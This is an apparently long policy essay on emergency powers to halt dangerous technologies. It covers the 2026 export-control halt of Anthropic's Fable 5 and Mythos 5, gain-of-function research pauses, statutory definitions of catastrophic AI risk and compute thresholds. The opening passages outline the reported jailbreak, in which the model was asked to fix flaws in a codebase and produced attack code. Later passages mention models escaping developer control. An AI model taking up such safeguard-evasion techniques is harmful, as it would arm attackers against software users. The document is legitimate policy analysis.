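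Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A White House official told POLITICO that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic later tested the findings itself and reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one piece of attack code Fable 5 had written.

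Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has given few details publicly. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said officials had evaluated the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, researchers from the center have since tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

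The disagreement concerns one term in the break-even formula, the share of the danger that a restriction removes. If eight other models could do the same thing, halting Fable 5 removed almost none of the danger from this technique. Officials may have feared that a gap discovered within two days meant others would follow, and that one of them would expose abilities which, by Anthropic's own account, no other model had. If they were right, the halt removed a good deal of danger. It would have been reasonable to stop the model for a few days to find out which view was right, but the letter set no such test and applied "until further notice".

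### What Anthropic could contest

Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and the two sides disagree about how much warning it got. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told POLITICO that nobody had begged or asked, and that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

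Going to court afterwards would have been harder than in most disputes with an agency. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statute or violated the Constitution, but it generally cannot bring the usual claim that a decision was unreasoned. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers, the company dropped the case once access returned. Whether using a model counts as exporting it therefore remains an open question.

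Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked for reasons. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether weaker models shared the worrying capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the order rescinded. They also asked whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later told the House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for the kind of letter the department had sent.

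### Why the restrictions ended

The department first relaxed the order on June 26, when it allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew all the controls, citing his officials' evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

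In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Any of these might have persuaded the department, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which had. The order did not state what would end it, so the episode does not show other developers how to satisfy the government, except perhaps by negotiating.

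### Voluntary testing and the SI Force

Ten days before the halt, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify, so the framework would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help design a virus. Developers can choose whether to take part, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

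Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the halt went against this approach. It did, but the halt was consistent with the order's text, which leaves every existing legal power in place. Those powers also affect how voluntary the framework is in practice. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". Mayer Brown records that on June 26 another developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The law did not require this, but the developer had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products for two weeks.

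The administration has since added more voluntary arrangements. On September 29 the president signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and technology executives signed what *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. On October 4 the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads the force and that the vice president and the Treasury Secretary are members. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives December 31 as the force's deadline for outside safety auditors. A president can set such a deadline for officials, but requiring a private company to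 hire an auditor would take the company's agreement or a power granted by Congress or the Constitution.

### The pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In its most contentious form, scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly to learn how a natural strain might become so. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly in mammals. It could only ask researchers with other funding to pause. Officials could make exceptions, and the National Institutes of Health soon let some projects resume, including work on animals for studying MERS.

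During the pause, the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board recommended a way of reviewing proposals. In December 2017, the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause as its parent department adopted a framework for judging risky experiments one at a time. This sequence is close to what Wansley proposes, except that the White House had set no end date for the pause, which lasted more than three years.

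Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed in May 2025, covered dangerous experiments on any infectious agent or toxin. It ended federal funding for these experiments in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended funding for them in the United States until officials had written a new policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. For research without federal money, the order could only direct officials to write a strategy and to propose legislation where they lacked authority.

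A condition on grants binds only those who accept them. In 2014 such a condition covered much of the relevant work, because American virologists depend heavily on federal grants. But a privately funded laboratory could run the same experiment the government had declined to fund, with the same risk to its neighbours. A grant condition would have little effect on a frontier AI developer, which raises its money from investors and customers.

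### The case for borrowing and the case against

The best argument for using powers written for other purposes is that they already exist. Congress may take years to write a dedicated statute, and a new danger could cause harm before then. Export controls already had officials, penalties and a procedure that the department could use within a day of Amazon's warning. The two models' offensive abilities were also public knowledge, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. The halt was easy to reverse, because Anthropic could switch the models back on, and it ended with somewhat stronger safeguards. If officials had been right about a wider failure, 18 days without the models would have been a small loss by comparison.

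A government can, however, act quickly without using powers written for other purposes. Emergency orders under the Clean Air Act take effect just as quickly, but they require a finding of danger and soon lapse unless the agency goes to court. The June letter had neither safeguard. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

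A poorly fitted restriction can also work against its purpose. Until the June 26 exemption, Anthropic could not lawfully give its own foreign researchers access to the models, although some of those researchers may have been best placed to repair the safeguards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter while leaving the jailbreak available to every American user.

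The grant pause did less damage where it was mistaken, because scientists who lost federal support could look for money elsewhere. It also required less proof, because a government deciding what to fund does not have to show that a particular laboratory is dangerous, and an applicant for a new grant has no right to receive one.

Political misuse is harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The EFF, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, calls those sanctions retaliation, and a judge blocked them with a preliminary injunction. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the halt. But the warning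 came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the restrictions ended within three weeks, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said they had nothing to do with the earlier feud. The evidence does not establish a political motive. The letter contained almost no explanation, whereas a published finding would have let outsiders compare the official reasons with the facts.

Anthropic itself said on the day of the halt that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would create such a power or a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid officials to use other powers for the same purpose. That ban would be risky if the new power were much slower to use than the existing one, which the Commerce Department used in a day.

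## Defining a catastrophic hazard: scale, irreversibility and human contribution

A statute that lets a regulator stop dangerous technologies has to define the dangers it covers. A definition that is too broad lets the regulator halt almost any product, while one that is too narrow will lead officials to stretch some other law to cover a new danger, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Most definitions combine some of three criteria: how large the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much of it results from an activity that a regulator can control.

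### Scale

American AI laws measure scale in casualties and dollars. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered damage of at least $500 million and "mass casualties", for which it gave no number. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes his complaint that the bill set "stringent standards" for even the simplest tasks a large AI system performs.

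A year later California enacted SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

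Other legislatures have copied this definition. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 people, in New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that align the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then enacted SB 315, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill in July that uses the same numbers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

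Scholars who study threats to civilisation set the threshold far higher. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report for the United Nations disaster office, gives the two figures at the bottom of the table.

| Law or definition | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No |
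| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Global catastrophe, usual scholarly line | Deaths of 10% of humanity, about 800 million | None | No |
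| Global catastrophe, stricter line | Deaths of 25% of humanity, about 2 billion, with severe disruption of systems such as food | None | No |

The scholarly threshold of 800 million people, or 10% of the world's population, is 16 million times the statutory threshold of 50, which the crash of a single airliner is large enough to meet. Stauffer and colleagues call the 10% figure arbitrary. They note that COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, only about 0.1% of the world's population, so it was not a global catastrophe by the scholarly definitions.

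The statutory numbers look just as arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 also used 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final law's opening findings do not explain the change to 50. The older thresholds of 100 lives and $1 billion were at least consistent with each other if a life is valued at $10 million. With 50 people, the implied value doubles to $20 million, and a serious injury counts as much as a death.

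A low harm threshold is still better for a regulator. An agency that had to predict 800 million deaths before acting could do nothing about a virus that might kill 20 million. But meeting a low threshold does not by itself justify an order. In the earlier break-even example, the restriction cost $2 billion, so it could not pay for itself by preventing a $1 billion loss, even if the disaster were certain. SB 53 does not need a cost test because disclosure is fairly cheap, but a power to halt a product does. The FRONTIER Act includes one in its definition of acceptable risk mitigation, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

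Drafters also have to define damage. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all exclude any fall in the value of shares. Otherwise, a false rumour that cut the value of a $200 billion company by 1% would count as causing $2 billion of damage, even if the shares recovered the same day.

### What "single incident" leaves out

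The words "single incident" distinguish a catastrophe from the injuries a popular product causes over time. Cars, ladders and painkillers each injure far more than 50 people a year, and an AI model with hundreds of millions of users will probably do the same. If a statute added up every injury connected with a product, its definition of catastrophe would cover most things people buy in large numbers.

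A threshold applied to each incident can exclude a great deal of harm that is spread across many incidents. Suppose an AI model defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but no single theft comes close to the $1 billion threshold. Or suppose hospitals use the model to calculate doses, and a flaw in it kills three patients in each of 40 hospitals. A regulator would call this one incident with 120 deaths, while the developer's lawyers would count 40 incidents, none of them catastrophic. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "incident", so a court would have to decide. A pandemic is easier to classify as one incident because it can begin with a single release, however long it lasts.

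In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that left the phrase out, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, and Obernolte's July bill added it. A compromise would cover a series of incidents with a common cause within a fixed period, such as a year. The fraud and the dosing errors would qualify, but unrelated accidents with the same product would not. Lawyers would argue about which incidents share a cause, but judges could draw on precedents from decades of disputes between insurers and their customers over what counts as one "occurrence".

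### Irreversibility

A useful definition of irreversibility must exclude the trivial sense in which every event is irreversible because nobody can change the past. *Human Survival, Risk, and Law* (Draper, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Richard Falk, who feared in 1971 that pollution would reach a point at which "no amount of feasible effort" could counteract it. The word "feasible" matters most because it extends the definition to harms that engineers could repair in theory but that no society could afford to.

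A harm can be irreversible because it is physically permanent. Nobody can revive a dead person or an extinct species, and a virus that has spread to every continent will probably stay. Other harms are irreversible because repair costs too much or takes too long. Workers could in principle scrape radioactive soil off an entire province, and a cleared forest may grow back in 300 years, but neither possibility helps the people who lived there. A third kind of harm destroys things that money can't replace with an equivalent. A city can rebuild a burnt library and buy new books, but it can't replace manuscripts that existed in only one copy.

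These cases need different kinds of evidence. Biologists can testify about whether a virus will persist, and engineers can estimate the cost of a clean-up. Whether a manuscript or a landscape is irreplaceable depends on what people value, and an agency has no special expertise in that. It would be sensible for the legislature to name the irreplaceable things itself, as laws on national parks and historic buildings do, and let the regulator assess permanence and cost.

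The legal case for treating permanent harm differently is that those who cause it may be unable to compensate for it. Under *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, a landowner who keeps something dangerous on his land does so "at his peril", because he must pay if it escapes. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that this breaks down for what he calls "catastrophic and irreversible ultrahazards", in which a small trigger could kill millions or change the planet for good. Whoever caused such a disaster could not pay for the harm, just as a judgment-proof firm cannot pay damages, so everyone else bears the risk.

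One of Johnson's examples is a particle collider that a US government laboratory started up in 2000. Some physicists had considered whether it might create a form of matter that would slowly consume the Earth. One risk model gave an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the chance of this, which the laboratory's own report called "a comfortable margin of error", and a later version lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. The true chance may have been zero. Still, Johnson calculates that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. Federal agencies often act against private firms over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

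Few AI laws use irreversibility as a criterion. The EU AI Act does so in its definition of a serious incident, which a company has to report. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller and Matilda, 2026) summarises the definition as any one of a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The American laws rely on scale alone, so a cyberattack that cost $2 billion would count even if every victim recovered within a month, while the permanent loss of a small town's only water supply might not.

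Academic definitions distinguish two levels of disaster by whether they are irreversible. Stauffer and colleagues use "global catastrophe" for a disaster from which humanity could recover, and reserve "existential" for extinction or an irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

A legislature could require harm to be irreversible as well as large. This would exclude most purely financial losses but change nothing for disasters that kill people, since every death is permanent. Alternatively, it could lower the scale threshold for irreversible harm, so that harm to the town's water supply would qualify at, say, $100 million. The second design is better because waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent.

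It also helps to ask whether anyone could withdraw the technology once it was in use, which is separate from whether the harm would be permanent. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but Meta could not recall the model whose safeguards researchers removed for $200. Both models might contribute to deaths, but a regulator can wait longer before acting on a model like Fable 5 because its developer can still switch it off.

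### Human contribution

The main reason for a statute to cover technological hazards and leave natural ones to other laws is that a stop order must be addressed to someone. A regulator can order a laboratory to close a freezer or a company to suspend a product, but it cannot prevent a volcanic eruption by issuing an order. In the break-even formula, the share of the danger that a stop order removes is therefore zero for a purely natural hazard, however large the loss.

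Natural and technological hazards are hard to separate cleanly. Stauffer and colleagues began with 302 hazards on a United Nations list and used a literature review and a survey of experts to identify ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. These include volcanic gases, pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, nuclear weapons and armed conflict. They added climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. People contribute to almost everything on the list. For example, bacteria evolve resistance naturally, but heavy use of antibiotics in medicine and farming speeds this up.

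The United Nations report separates a hazard from exposure (who and what is in its way) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them). Even earthquakes do most of their damage through badly built buildings, so a statute that counted every human contribution to a disaster would cover earthquakes too. The statute should count only human contributions to the hazard itself, and leave building safety to planning and construction law.

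The AI laws also exclude some hazards that are entirely human-made. California's and New York's laws and the FRONTIER Act do not count risks from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic risks. States have little choice about this, because they generally cannot regulate federal agencies. Congress could cover these risks, and the danger from a military model does not depend on who owns it. Johnson found that existing law mostly leaves federal agencies to decide for themselves whether their own experiments are acceptably safe, and the FRONTIER Act would leave that gap open for AI.

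### Material contribution and public information

A frontier model rarely causes harm alone. In a biological attack, for example, someone has to ask the model for help, buy the equipment and release the virus. A law that required the model to be the sole cause would hardly ever apply, so the statutes require only that the model "materially contribute". In ordinary English, a person who lends a burglar a crowbar contributes to the burglary, even if the burglar might have got in without it. The word "materially" excludes trivial help, such as correcting an attacker's spelling, but none of the definitions specifies how much help is enough to count.

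New York's original bill was more explicit. It covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The amended Act drops that condition, which gives regulators more discretion but leaves developers less certain about which harms count.

The statutes also exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The reasoning is that a model adds no danger by repeating a publicly available chemistry textbook. The scope of the exclusion depends heavily on how a court interprets "form". If the steps for making a toxin are scattered across 200 public scientific papers, some of them wrong, a model that picks out the right steps, puts them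 in order and explains why the last attempt failed provides something that no public source does. A court could reasonably find that the model's answer has no public equivalent, but a court that considered each fact separately would find that all of them are already public.

The other source must also not be a foundation model. Without this condition, one developer could release a dangerous model, and every other developer could then say that its own model revealed nothing new. The FRONTIER Act is less consistent on this point. It keeps the exclusion but replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and does not say whether help from another AI model counts as public.

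The Fable 5 dispute shows why this could matter. Anthropic reported that other models could find the same software flaws. California's law would probably not apply, because it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a user was giving the instructions in this case. The FRONTIER Act might apply, because it adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. If it did, Anthropic could argue that anyone could get the same help elsewhere, and the government could reply that other AI models are no excuse. Congress would do better to ignore other models when defining the hazard and consider them only when judging how much danger an order would remove.

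### When a tool only raises the odds

Material contribution is hardest to judge when a model makes a malicious user somewhat more likely to succeed. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 2% chance of success without the model and 3% with it. The model then raises the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. If a success kills 100,000 people on average, the model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year.

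Suppose one of the groups succeeds. Its chance of success was 3 percent with the model and would have been 2 percent without it, so there is only a one-in-three chance that the attack would have failed without the model. In an ordinary injury case, the victim usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not made the difference. The victims of this attack and every similar one would therefore lose, even though the model accounts for a third of the deaths. A regulator acting beforehand can consider the total harm without having to establish what caused any particular attack. A statute could make this clear by measuring material contribution as the expected harm that the model adds.

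The increase is also hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, so that researchers can compare their success rates. The design is sound, but detecting small differences requires very large trials. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 2% one, researchers would need nearly 4,000 novices in each group.

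Researchers can use fewer participants if they test single steps, because novices succeed at these more often. However, testers who see only a modest improvement at each step could easily underestimate the effect on the whole attack. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 8%, assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. Raising the chance at each step to 70% raises the overall chance to about 17%.

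The trial also cannot measure how many more people would try because of the model. If AI made the task look easy enough that 20 groups tried each year instead of 10, the expected number of successes would double again, to 0.6. New York's first bill would have covered this, because it mentioned making a harm "easier" as well as more likely.

### Five hazards compared

An engineered pathogen meets all three criteria because one release could kill millions, nobody could recall the virus, and the laboratory that made it is under human control. The difficulty is choosing whom to regulate. The laboratory contributes most, but the company that sold it DNA and the developer of the AI model it consulted may also have contributed materially. An order to the laboratory would remove the most danger, but a regulator that cannot identify the laboratory may only be able to regulate the supplier or the developer.

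A large asteroid impact could be worse than any pathogen, and Stauffer and colleagues use one as their example of an event that could cause human extinction directly. Because no human activity creates this hazard, a regulator has nothing to prohibit, and the right response is to pay for telescopes and perhaps a means of deflection. But if a mining company planned to move an asteroid closer to Earth, a regulator could forbid the manoeuvre.

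Dam failures can have both natural and human causes. The Banqiao dam in China failed during a typhoon in 1975 and killed tens of thousands of people. The rain was natural, but engineers had decided how high to build the dam and operators controlled how much water it held. The deaths were irreversible, although people could rebuild the valley. For the purposes of regulation, the human contribution is high, because a regulator who finds a crack can order the operator to lower the water.

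The dam example also shows a weakness in the criteria, which do not separate new dangers from familiar ones. Dams, chemical plants and passenger aircraft all meet the criteria, but they already have inspectors who understand how they fail. A general statute based on the three criteria alone would give a second regulator power over every airline. The AI laws avoid this by naming the technology. A law for technologies that do not exist yet would need another limit, such as a rule that it applies only where no other agency has the power to act.

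An autonomous cyberattack could easily cause more than $1 billion in losses. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which spread by itself but involved no AI, cost an estimated $10 billion. Much of the loss from such an attack is business that companies could not do while their computers were down, and it is unclear whether lost business counts as "damage to, or loss of, property". Companies with good backups can usually recover, so the harm is mostly reversible unless the attack destroys equipment or shuts a hospital. The human contribution is easy to judge if a model acts alone. If a criminal chooses the target and the model does everything else, the parties will disagree about whether human oversight was "meaningful".

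The statutes deliberately exclude slow social harm. If people gradually lost the ability to tell real news from fabricated news and stopped believing either, this might harm a whole country and be very hard to undo. But there would be no single incident, and dozens of companies would contribute, as would the people who share the stories. Stauffer and colleagues nonetheless list the erosion of trust and cooperation among the features of hazards that escalate, and note that some of these hazards grow over long periods.

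An emergency order would still be unsuitable for slow harms. Halting one product for a month would do little about a harm that takes ten years to develop, and no test during that month would show whether the order had worked. Ordinary rulemaking is slow, but these harms leave time for it. Excluding them from a law about emergency powers is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody takes the exclusion as proof that slow harms are small.

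### Proxies for coverage

The three criteria describe the harm, but a company needs to know whether the law applies to it before any harm occurs, and often before its product exists. Legislatures therefore use proxies, which are easily checked features that tend to accompany the danger.

The oldest proxy is a list, such as the one used by the Federal Select Agent Program in the United States to regulate laboratories that work with certain pathogens and toxins. Johnson describes the program as covering about four dozen types of pathogen. A scientist can check the list in a minute, but it cannot include a virus that nobody has discovered or made yet, and it may cover harmless relatives of a listed virus because they share its name. The 2014 pause in virus research named three kinds of virus, while the order for the 2025 pause covered dangerous experiments on any infectious agent or toxin. The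 later wording has fewer gaps, but each laboratory has to judge for itself which experiments are dangerous.

For AI, the usual proxy is the amount of computation used in training. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) as well as the original training run.

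Computing power became a popular proxy because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can roughly verify it from the number of chips. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both advantages when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. But the proxy may fail. SB 53 also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Newsom had similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

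Spending and revenue are proxies for the size of the company. The three state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's revenue test replaced one based on computing costs. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending. A "large" developer must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

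Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as large only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test, so a company that had raised $30 billion from investors and spent it all on training, but had not yet sold anything, would not count. It could have the most capable model in the world and no duty to publish a safety framework. A test based on spending alone would close this gap, and a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can presumably afford to write a safety plan.

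Tested capability is the closest proxy to the danger itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make and use a biological weapon. But a model cannot be tested before it exists, so a developer cannot know before training whether the law will apply. Testers may also miss an ability that a determined user would find later.

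In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out a serious drawback. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

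The proxies work best in combination. Computing power or spending can determine who has to run tests, because a company can check either one early and at little cost. The test results can then determine which models face restrictions. The legislature can set the threshold for testing low, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless pays only for the tests.

### A threshold that can only rise

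Recent evidence suggests 10^26 is already too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing power than that. His colleague Sam McCandlish said many had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

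Anthropic has confirmed that its figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The finding would matter less if the figure left it out, because the statutes count reinforcement learning. A reply to the post adds that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may well be above the threshold. If so, the laws still apply to Anthropic as a developer, because it has trained at least one frontier model. But the duties to assess and report on a model apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover many of Anthropic's other products.

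Smaller models can also acquire abilities from larger ones through distillation. New York's first bill covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, however little computing power it used. The amended Act has no such clause. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in the laboratory, and sell a distilled version that does nearly as much but falls below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The bill also tells the official to set each threshold so that it includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. This instruction conflicts with the ban on lowering thresholds whenever algorithms improve. If better methods cut the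 computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as dangerous as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. To keep such a model covered, the official would have to lower the computing threshold, which the bill does not allow.

The upward-only rule lets the agency raise the threshold as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so that it doesn't eventually cover ordinary firms with ordinary models. An agency that could also lower the threshold could extend its own power to thousands of companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and some Supreme Court justices are wary of that kind of discretion. But the rule leaves the agency unable to correct a threshold that is too high because better algorithms have made models more capable for the same amount of computation. Kaplan thinks better algorithms account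 for most of the recent growth in capability, so the threshold is more likely to end up too high than too low.

California's law is no easier to adjust. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises this arrangement as a model for Congress. Miller and Matilda consider the EU more flexible. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

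Congress could borrow the idea of letting the agency designate individual models but keep the threshold fixed in statute, so that small companies could rely on it when planning their work. A model below the threshold would come under the law only if tests showed that it had a dangerous ability and the agency published a finding about that particular model.

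## How much evidence the regulator needs

The statute has to specify how much evidence the regulator needs to find that a particular AI model, virus or chemical is dangerous. This involves three separate choices, which people often conflate by calling the required amount "low" or "high": how probable the harm must be, how sure the regulator must be of that probability, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

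### Probability, confidence and the burden of proof

Probability estimates about new technologies could usually change a lot with more information. They are like a guess that an unfamiliar mushroom has a one-in-six chance of being poisonous, which a minute with a field guide could move close to zero or close to one. The chance of rolling a six on a die is also one in six, but more information wouldn't change it.

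A law that requires confidence as well as probability can block a restriction that is worth its cost. Suppose biologists see a 30% chance that an altered virus can spread through the air. If it can, work on it has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, and if it can't, there is no danger. The overall chance of disaster is 1.5%, well above the 0.4% break-even probability in the earlier example. But a regulator who had to show that the virus probably could spread would fail, because 30% is less than half. The same law might also allow a restriction that costs more than it saves. If the biologists were 60% sure that the virus could spread, but put the chance of disaster in that case at only 0.5%, the overall chance would be 0.3%, which is below the break-even probability.

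The burden of proof matters most when nobody has done the research. A drug company pays for trials because it has to prove that its drug is safe. If the regulator had to prove the drug dangerous, the company would have much less reason to run trials, since a bad result would give the regulator the evidence it needed.

### From "may present" to "significant risk"

American statutes usually set the threshold in a few words. The table runs roughly from the weakest wording to the strictest.

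| Wording | Law | What the regulator has to show | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may present an unreasonable risk" | Toxic Substances Control Act | A reasonable basis for suspecting harm | Order tests, or restrict a new chemical |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | Clean Air Act | A rational prediction of danger, even if nobody has yet been harmed | Set emission standards for new vehicles |
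| "imminent and substantial endangerment" | Hazardous-waste law | A serious threat that may already exist | Order a clean-up or go to court |
| "significant risk" | Occupational Safety and Health Act, as the Supreme Court reads it | That a risk large enough to matter probably exists | Set permanent exposure limits |

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order tests on a chemical already on sale if it "may present" an unreasonable risk. The agency generally has to find that the chemical "presents" such a risk before it can restrict it. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the EPA needs more than a theoretical basis for suspecting a risk before it orders tests, but does not have to show that harm is probable.

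The table's order is only approximate, because the wordings differ in more than strictness. The hazardous-waste law requires little certainty, since the waste only has to be one that "may present" a danger, but that danger must be both imminent and substantial. "Significant risk" is at the bottom of the table because of how the Supreme Court interpreted the workplace law in a case about benzene, although the phrase sounds milder than "endangerment".

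### Leaded petrol

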